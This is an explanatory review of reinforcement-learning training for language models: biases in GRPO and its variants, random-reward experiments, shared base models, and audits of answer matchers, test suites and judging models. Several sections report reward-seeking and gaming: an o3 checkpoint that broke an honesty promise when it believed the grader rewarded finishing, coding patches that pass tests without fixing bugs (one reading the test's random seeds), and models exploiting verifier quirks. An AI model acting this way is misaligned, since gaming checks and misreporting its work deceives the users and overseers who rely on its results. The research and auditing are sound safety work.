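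Clipping can favour common behaviour even if a coin flip decides the reward. Positive and negative advantages are then equally likely, and the pushes on a token cancel out as long as its ratio stays within the limits. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below the lower limit, only upward pushes remain. A rare token can cross either limit, so it gets corrections in both directions. The token at 90% can cross only the lower limit, so any correction it gets is upward. This bias is one proposed explanation for why some models improve when trained on random rewards. It may be weak in practice, because the token would have to fall from 90% to 72% before the correction applied, and there is no clipping if a developer makes only one update from each batch.

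GRPO also favours common behaviour for a simpler reason, which has nothing to do with clipping. Suppose a model has two methods that both give the right answer, and it uses method X half the time and method Y a tenth of the time. Both earn the same advantage A, but the model samples X five times as often, so X gets five times as many pushes. In the simplest case, where training adjusts a separate score for each method, the ratio between the two probabilities changes at the rate

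d/dt log(p_X / p_Y) = A (p_X − p_Y),

which is positive whenever X is more common and A is positive. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* refers to this kind of process as "rich-get-richer".

GRPO tends to make a model rely even more on the methods it already uses most. This is probably the algorithm's most important consequence for correlated failure, and it can make failures either more or less correlated. Two developers who start from the same base model start with the same common methods, so training will tend to strengthen the same methods in both models. If the favoured method fails on some type of question, both models will fail on those questions. Developers with different base models may start with different favoured methods, in which case GRPO could make their models less alike.

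### What Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO change

Researchers have known about most of these biases since 2025 and have published modified formulas to remove them. The table compares four versions.

| Version | Weight of each token | Divides by σ | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Smaller in longer answers | Yes | Each token, with equal limits up and down |
| Dr. GRPO | Equal | No | Each token, with equal limits up and down |
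| DAPO | Equal within the group | Yes | Each token, with more room upward |
| GSPO | Smaller in longer answers | Yes | The whole answer at once |

Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. DAPO gives tokens equal weight and raises the upper clipping limit, typically to 1.28, so that a token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.56% instead of 2.4%. It also skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and adds a penalty that grows as answers approach the maximum length. GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole answer, and keeps or clips the answer as a whole. It is mainly meant to stabilize training for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network and the token ratios are especially noisy.

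Giving all tokens equal weight also introduces a bias. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and average 1,000 tokens, while the four wrong ones average 4,000. GRPO gives the correct and wrong sets equal weight. Huang and colleagues show that with equal token weights, each set's weight is proportional to its average length. The wrong answers therefore count four times as much, and training consists mostly of making them less probable. If the correct answers are longer, they count more instead.

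Huang and colleagues tested the two averaging rules on two Qwen models, keeping the rest of DAPO the same. On one set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, equal token weights gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a slightly higher peak accuracy across six benchmarks (36.0% against 35.8%). For Qwen3-1.7B, the original averaging gave the higher accuracy (49.5% against 48.8%). Chance could explain gaps this small, and the results do not support the idea that either rule is better for every model.

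Developers may not choose between the rules deliberately. Huang and colleagues note that equal token weights are the default in verl, an open-source training framework that they and Liu and colleagues both used. Developers who keep the default share its bias even if their reports give the algorithm different names, and two developers who both report using "GRPO" may be training with opposite biases.

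Liu and colleagues carried out the clearest test of whether such details matter. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text, once with GRPO and once with GSPO, changing only the loss function. The model's answers grew longer during training with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO. They argue that this happens because GSPO clips many more tokens than GRPO and, with the raised upper limit they also used, clips wrong answers more often than correct ones. In their account, correct answers then dominate the updates, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them. When they multiplied each answer's term in GSPO by its length, answers grew longer again.

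If all developers moved from GRPO to GSPO at once, their new models might therefore cut their reasoning short instead of rambling, and would still share a flaw. Using a mixture of algorithms would make a shared flaw less likely, but developers tend to adopt whichever version currently works best.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The biases described so far concern how a model writes. Reward-seeking would be more serious. A reward-seeking model aims at whatever it believes its grader rewards, instead of what its users or developers want. A grader is anything that scores the model's output, including a verifier.

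*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in how often a trait appears into separate, measurable training pressures. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments (types of task, each with its grader), such as reward-seeking.

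In lecture slides from December, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning for current agents covers about a million environments, and reports over 100 million attempts for one recent model, Beam. If a developer spread 100 million attempts evenly over a million environments, a skill that helps in only one environment would have at most 100 chances to earn a reward. The habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying it could earn rewards in all 100 million attempts. With only ten environments, each skill specific to one environment would have ten million chances, and the general habit would have a much smaller advantage.

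An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the same prediction. It also predicts that the less likely a model is to reason about reward before training, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to take over. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the variety required against the initial probability is close to a straight line. Making reward-seeking rare in the base model would therefore delay the problem, but enough variety in training could still cause it.

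The argument depends on what the model learns in one environment carrying over to others, so it applies to every strategy that carries over, including good ones. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, though it isn't reward-seeking. Careful checking and sound reasoning should benefit from varied environments in the same way. Reward-seeking has an advantage over them only where graders make mistakes or reward something other than the intended behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of the motivations that training would strongly favour, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

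### What happened during one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained only for capabilities and included no safety training. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right behavior, so the researchers distinguished them by changing what the model believed about its grader.

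They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that follows OpenAI's leadership rather than its grader should break the promise less often when its documents implied that leadership prefers honesty.

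The late checkpoint did the opposite, breaking the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers also ran 14 evaluations on harmless coding style choices, such as double or single quotation marks. On average, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preference changed comparatively little. A general increase in their readiness to act on the documents would have changed that preference too.

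This is good evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in o3, and it would be hard to explain by the documents alone. It does not test Apollo's prediction about variety, because any increase in variety at the later checkpoints came with more training. It also does not test GRPO, since OpenAI has not published o3's algorithm. But the argument about variety does not depend on GRPO's formula and should apply to other algorithms that reinforce rewarded answers.

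If many developers' models independently become reward-seeking, their failures could become correlated even without shared weights, text or a shared verifier. But the models would fail on the same inputs only if they had similar beliefs about what graders reward. OpenAI describes how a model may recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A model that misjudged its grader in a different way would fail on different inputs.

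### From a shared formula to a shared flaw

A formula can show which way training pushes a model without determining where the model ends up. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B, with GRPO 60 times. Every run lasted 600 steps and used the same 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself, in the same order. Thirty runs used one version of the request for a reward and 30 used another, and within each version only the random seed differed. The finished models still differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Communist Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense.

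Zhong calls this a toy project, and its unusual reward scheme favours divergence. The model chose its own reward, from 0 to 9, with no criteria, so a small accident early in training could change both its answers and how it scored later ones. A verifier with an answer key would keep the runs much closer together on correctness. But they could still diverge on anything the key does not check, such as tone or what the model says about itself. In those areas, even runs with the same base model, data and algorithm may not develop the same flaw.

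In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues studied 13 models and 10 algorithms and found that the main part of the weight change moves in nearly a straight line throughout training. They could predict a model's later weights from its early checkpoints. However, two models whose weights both move in nearly straight lines can still end up behaving quite differently.

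The training data can reverse a bias that the formula predicts. When Liu and colleagues trained their vision model with GSPO on questions about diagrams and science, its answers became shorter. When they added mathematics problems that need longer reasoning, its answers became longer with the same algorithm. Presumably, longer answers were more often correct on the new problems, and the reward for correctness outweighed the bias towards brevity.

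The length of training matters beyond its effect on o3. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO's averaging rule reached a peak accuracy of 49.5%, then fell to 44.8% by the end of the 500-step run. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Still, a developer could release noticeably different models from the same run by stopping early or late.

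Changing the starting model can make a training effect much weaker. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) used GRPO to train models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Training ran for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved on questions from new subjects and on separate alignment tests. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these newer models much, and that the models started with less room to improve. Both explanations depend on how well the data suits the starting model, which the GRPO formula does not describe.

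## Experiments that run the same training on different base models

In the best-known experiment that ran the same training on different base models, most of the rewards were weak or meaningless, and the results depended heavily on the base model.

### Random rewards on ten models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 families on the same mathematics problems. (OLMo 2 is the predecessor of Olmo 3.) They trained each model with five different rewards and changed nothing else. The table shows the results after 300 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

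| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three quarters of the gain it got from true rewards. With random rewards, the Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the OLMo 2 models made large gains only with true rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account by one of the study's co-authors, gave smaller gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 15.8 points with random rewards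 and 24.6 with true ones. The difference between model families is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

The age of the test also mattered. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models' training data, the weak and meaningless rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

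### Code reasoning in Qwen

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It could not run the code, so it wrote the output itself, often correctly. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Its frequency rose above 90% during training with weak or meaningless rewards, and reached 95.6% with random rewards.

This helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its answers with code were right more than twice as often as those without. The same habit lowered accuracy in other models, as the table shows. The last column gives MATH-500 accuracy before and after the researchers forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

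| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% → 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% → 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% → 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% → 15.2% |

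Rewards that improved both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B moved them in opposite directions, although the two models come from the same company and generation. On average, 58.3% of the math model's gain came from questions on which it switched from words to code, while 93.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from questions on which it switched from code to words. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to how it tends to answer questions and whether that tendency helps it.

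Greater use of code can't fully explain the gains, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the model had used code on every question and kept the 60.9% accuracy of its code answers, it would have gained 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers without Python. The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder tests. They suspect that training also encouraged other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

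### Clipping, memorized questions and model strength

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain has to come from the algorithm, the model or the test. Each of the three main explanations has experimental support.

Shao and colleagues blame the bias towards common tokens that GRPO's clipping creates. They switched clipping off in three ways, once in the code and twice by changing batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. The rise in code reasoning and the reliable gain in accuracy both disappeared, though individual runs still improved or deteriorated by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper limit on the bias from clipping and found it too small to act as a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model more confident in what it already does, but not necessarily more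 accurate.

Qwen may instead have been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems, many of which nobody could solve from the visible part. On LiveMathBench, a test from May 2025, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data.

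Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the generated problems were long calculations with awkward decimals, so they differed from competition problems in type as well as novelty, and a habit that helps with one type may be useless for the other.

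Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that as Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to it and the full text less so. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. They also located neurons in Qwen's middle layers that affect the recall of memorized answers, and could raise or lower performance on contaminated tests by adjusting those neurons. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination, so developers who chose a newer Qwen base may not have avoided the problem.

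Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on model strength. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a good model because it is usually right, so few wrong answers get rewarded. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen cannot explain. However, Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are correct too. Having mostly correct answers may limit the harm, but something else has to produce the improvement.

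Much of that improvement may have been available without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the original team, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template severely lowers the base model's score, and that training largely restores it to the level reached without the template. A model that initially scores well below its real ability can gain a lot from learning how to present an answer.

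Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination makes the MATH-500 figures for Qwen unreliable, and the prompt effect makes the gain look larger than it was. The choice between the explanations matters less for correlated failure, because the base model had the code reasoning, memorized answers and general ability before reinforcement learning began, and any developer who starts from the same weights gets them too.

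### Two OLMo checkpoints with identical answers and rewards

In ordinary training, different models write different answers and so are rewarded for different things. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by training two checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same answers. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic school arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the answers and then trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

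| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint had seen only 0.13% more text, but it gained far more from the same material. This is a problem for the argument from model strength. That argument depends on how many wrong answers the coin rewards, and the number was the same for both checkpoints. Stronger models may still respond better for some other reason, since the later checkpoint was also more accurate at the start. Memorized test questions can't explain the result, because the problems were synthetic.

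Luck strongly affects the averages. In the second row of the table, one of the sixteen runs gained 66.5 points, so the other fifteen must have averaged a gain of only about 0.4.

Mao and colleagues also ran ordinary random-reward training, in which the model writes new answers as it learns, from twelve checkpoints in this later stage. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. An experimenter who tested only one OLMo model could easily have concluded that random rewards do not help OLMo models.

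The successful runs may have learned something fairly superficial. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's accuracy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could hardly have learned arithmetic from random tokens, but it could have become better at using arithmetic skills it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that it may only have learned to write out its answers more reliably.

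In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the base model with a simpler task. A model earned a reward only if it produced a particular film quotation. Before training, Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in about 3.5% of attempts. It made no progress for about 40 training steps, then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. When the reward gave partial credit for coming close, training could teach behaviour that a model almost never showed at first. The result therefore depends most on the base model when the verifier only accepts or rejects, as most verifiers in the published recipes do.

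Results also depend on the training questions. According to Clay and colleagues, random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics questions can strengthen answers the model already favours, while random rewards on a broad mixture make its output more random and its performance worse. Developers who train the same base model on different questions may therefore strengthen different habits in it.

### Whether RLVR narrows models to the same forms of reasoning

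A habit raises the risk of correlated failure more if training also removes the alternatives. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, and sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training questions at several points during training. The answers grew more alike in wording, logic and meaning under both algorithms, even though DAPO's higher clipping limit is meant to encourage variety. By the end, the reasoning for most questions fell into a few groups, typically two to four.

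The narrowing was stronger on questions from the training set. The model used at most two forms of reasoning on 45% of those questions, compared with 22% of unfamiliar ones. Models trained on the same questions might therefore become more alike on those questions than on new ones, if they narrow to the same forms of reasoning.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on that condition. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch so they would know exactly what text the models had seen. The text included three collections of worked mathematics problems, each in a recognizable format. Two had solutions in code and one had solutions in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, the models quickly stopped using all but one of the formats. Accuracy on the first attempt rose, but in a closely tracked run, the share of problems the model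 could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly.

The format that survived depended on the size of the model. After pretraining on the same mixture and the same reinforcement learning, a 150-million-parameter model settled on the short programs of a dataset called TinyGSM, while a one-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language. Before reinforcement learning, ordinary language had been the larger model's least common format.

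Among the smaller models, however, most runs ended with TinyGSM's format, although Zhao and colleagues had varied the pretraining mixture. Different base models can evidently converge on one format if they are the same size and share some data. Training did not always favor the format a model used most at the start. One small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the format of a second dataset and 28% in TinyGSM's, but training shifted it to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the second dataset's share of the pretraining data, the model started with similar proportions, but the same training shifted it to the second dataset's format and its accuracy fell.

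None of these studies shows that base models from different developers narrow to the same forms. Zhang and colleagues measured how many forms remained in a single Qwen model, but two models could each keep three forms and share none of them. Zhao and colleagues used models far smaller than any a company would release, and they tracked formats, which may or may not correspond to errors.

### Whether RLVR changes how a model represents its errors

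Two models could use the same method and still make different mistakes if reinforcement learning taught one of them to notice when a step was wrong. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for such a change in 13 checkpoints from the RLVR stage of a small OLMo 2 model. They planted three types of arithmetic mistake in the model's reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its activations.

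Detection was about equally good at every checkpoint, with scores between 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of mistake (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The same method told early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 when it used activations at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Training changed how the model produced its answer but left its representation of these mistakes much the same.

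The model did not narrow in this case. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Because the improvement was modest, there was little internal change to find. The first checkpoint also came 200 steps into training, so the study would have missed any earlier changes. It covers one model and one type of task, and larger models may behave differently.

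*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) sampled text from the base model and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of it. A few different tokens can alter the rest of an answer considerably, but the base model still supplies the great majority of the text and presumably most of its mistakes.

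### What sharing a base model means for developers and researchers

Models trained with the same algorithm can have different flaws if they started from different base models. For example, if one developer trains Qwen with GRPO and another trains Llama with it, the shared algorithm alone is a weak reason to expect both models to fail in the same ways.

Developers who start from the same base model, by contrast, share the habits that reinforcement learning can amplify. Suppose that two companies build on Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote code in 92% of its answers and was less accurate when it did. If both use a weak reward that leaves this habit in place, both products will tend to fail on questions where writing code without running it leads to wrong answers. Accurate rewards moved the model away from code, so a good verifier can remove a shared weakness. Chance and different training questions will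 also make the two products differ. These experiments measured each model's accuracy and habits but not how often two finished models were wrong on the same question, so how far the remaining overlap leads to joint failures is still an inference.

Research findings can also fail together, because many papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning tested their methods only or mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on all ten models. One method rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen, but with few exceptions they failed on the other model families. Ten papers that each report a gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 are much weaker support than they appear, because the same contaminated test and the same badly chosen prompt could have produced all ten gains.

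A developer who adopts such a method may see no improvement on another base model, and on Qwen may mistake a higher score on an old test for better reasoning. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and comparing them against a run with meaningless rewards. Wu and colleagues add that the test questions should be free of contamination. The research on narrowing has some of the same weakness, since Zhang and colleagues used only one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in their main experiments on how reasoning converges during training.

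## Audits of shared verifiers and their effect on training

Developers who start from different base models may still use the same verifier. Answer matchers, which compare a final answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and judging models more often accept wrong ones.

### Answer matchers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A perfect matcher would accept every rewrite, but four common configurations each rejected some, at very different rates.

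| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek's earlier mathematics model | 95.2% |
| Three-step comparison (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% |

The last two rows are two settings of the library that Open-R1 uses, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they compared. Most of the mistakes had little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting, where even a full stop after the answer could cause one. Real models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how many correct answers a verifier would reject during training.

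*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify and two other popular matchers, one from the verl training framework and one from the Qwen team, on answers written by an R1-distilled model. More than 99% of the answers that each matcher accepted were correct. But the matchers recognized only 86% of the correct answers on average, and only 78% on one of the harder datasets. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve questions whose answers are harder to compare.

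Different matchers can make the same mistake without sharing code. *TinyV* (2025) describes a correct answer that both Math-Verify and a separate program, Prime Verifier, reject. It attributes most such errors to ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, which any program built for formulas is likely to handle badly.

False positives are rarer, but Xin found some in the three-step comparison, which tolerates a relative error of 0.01% and so accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected all off-by-one answers when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or higher. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

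### Test suites

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch for each, and tests decide whether it works. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch and the reference fix to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, but it included three tasks where the model had submitted the correct fix.

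The 57.8% probably overstates the risk in training. The attacker saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, the rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. With part of the reference visible, only 21.8% of tasks had a Sonnet 5.5 patch that differed from the reference on an input described in the bug report.

Models that are not trying to cheat also write wrong patches that pass. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, and 26.8% of the patches failed. However, stricter tests can reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they demanded details specific to the reference fix. After those changes, the stronger tests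 rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. According to Rajan, OpenAI found that the original tests also rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed.

Developers use SWE-bench Verified mainly to evaluate models, so Rajan also checked public training data. The SWE-smith team released 5,016 records of an agent's successful attempts at coding tasks and fine-tuned SWE-agent-LM-32B on them. Rajan examined 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of the wrong patches detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Similar checks gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another training set, and 2.3% for a sample of Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked these verdicts, and two reviewing models disagreed on many of the SWE-smith cases.

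### Judging models

Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a judging model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, was stricter in another test, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Empty or formulaic answers can also fool judges. Huang and colleagues found this weakness in both general-purpose models and models fine-tuned for grading. Larger models were usually, but not always, harder to fool. Judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much more resistant. A panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests, because the judges' errors are correlated.

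### How random errors slow learning

A correct answer earns the reward with a probability of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns it with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the useful signal is the difference between the two:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

J is about 0.90 (1 − 0 − 0.104) for the matcher on MATH-500 and about 0.50 (1 − 0.336 − 0.162) for the judge. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin flip has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

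Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for GRPO. In the simplest case, a model gives a wrong answer with probability p, which changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether the model gets better or worse. When half the model's answers are right, this formula gives a learning speed of 90% of the maximum for the matcher and 51% for the judge. In theory, the judge's errors only delay the model's improvement.

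The derivation assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A model cannot learn to cause such errors. To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which started at 12.8% accuracy, on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed some of the test results at random.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
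|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved clearly when J was positive, hardly changed at 0 and collapsed at −0.1. The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do somewhat more damage than false negatives.

These runs lasted 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether training with noisy rewards would eventually catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with injected errors and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation.

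Tolerance for random errors also depends on the model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards reversed on some questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% when none did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

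Real verifier errors are not fully random either. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a matcher's failures on eight answers to the same question, reported in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), but note that question difficulty may explain part of it. When the matcher rejects all eight answers, the model learns nothing from that question.

### How models learn to exploit systematic errors

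A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the verifier's error rates as training proceeds. J calculated at the start of training may therefore be a poor predictor of the result.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding specific errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to add and subtract decimals. Before training, the Qwen model got 20.6% of the problems right and the Olmo model got 16.2%. The table gives their accuracy after training.

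| Verifier's error | Qwen3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

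The systematic false negative did little harm because the models stopped using the rejected format. The systematic false positives did much more harm, though their effects varied. When "Certainly" triggered the false positive, the models started with the word and mostly still reasoned properly, but they had no further incentive to get the answer right. When "python" triggered it, they began writing code and inventing its output. The same code reasoning helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B under spurious rewards, but here it produced wrong answers.

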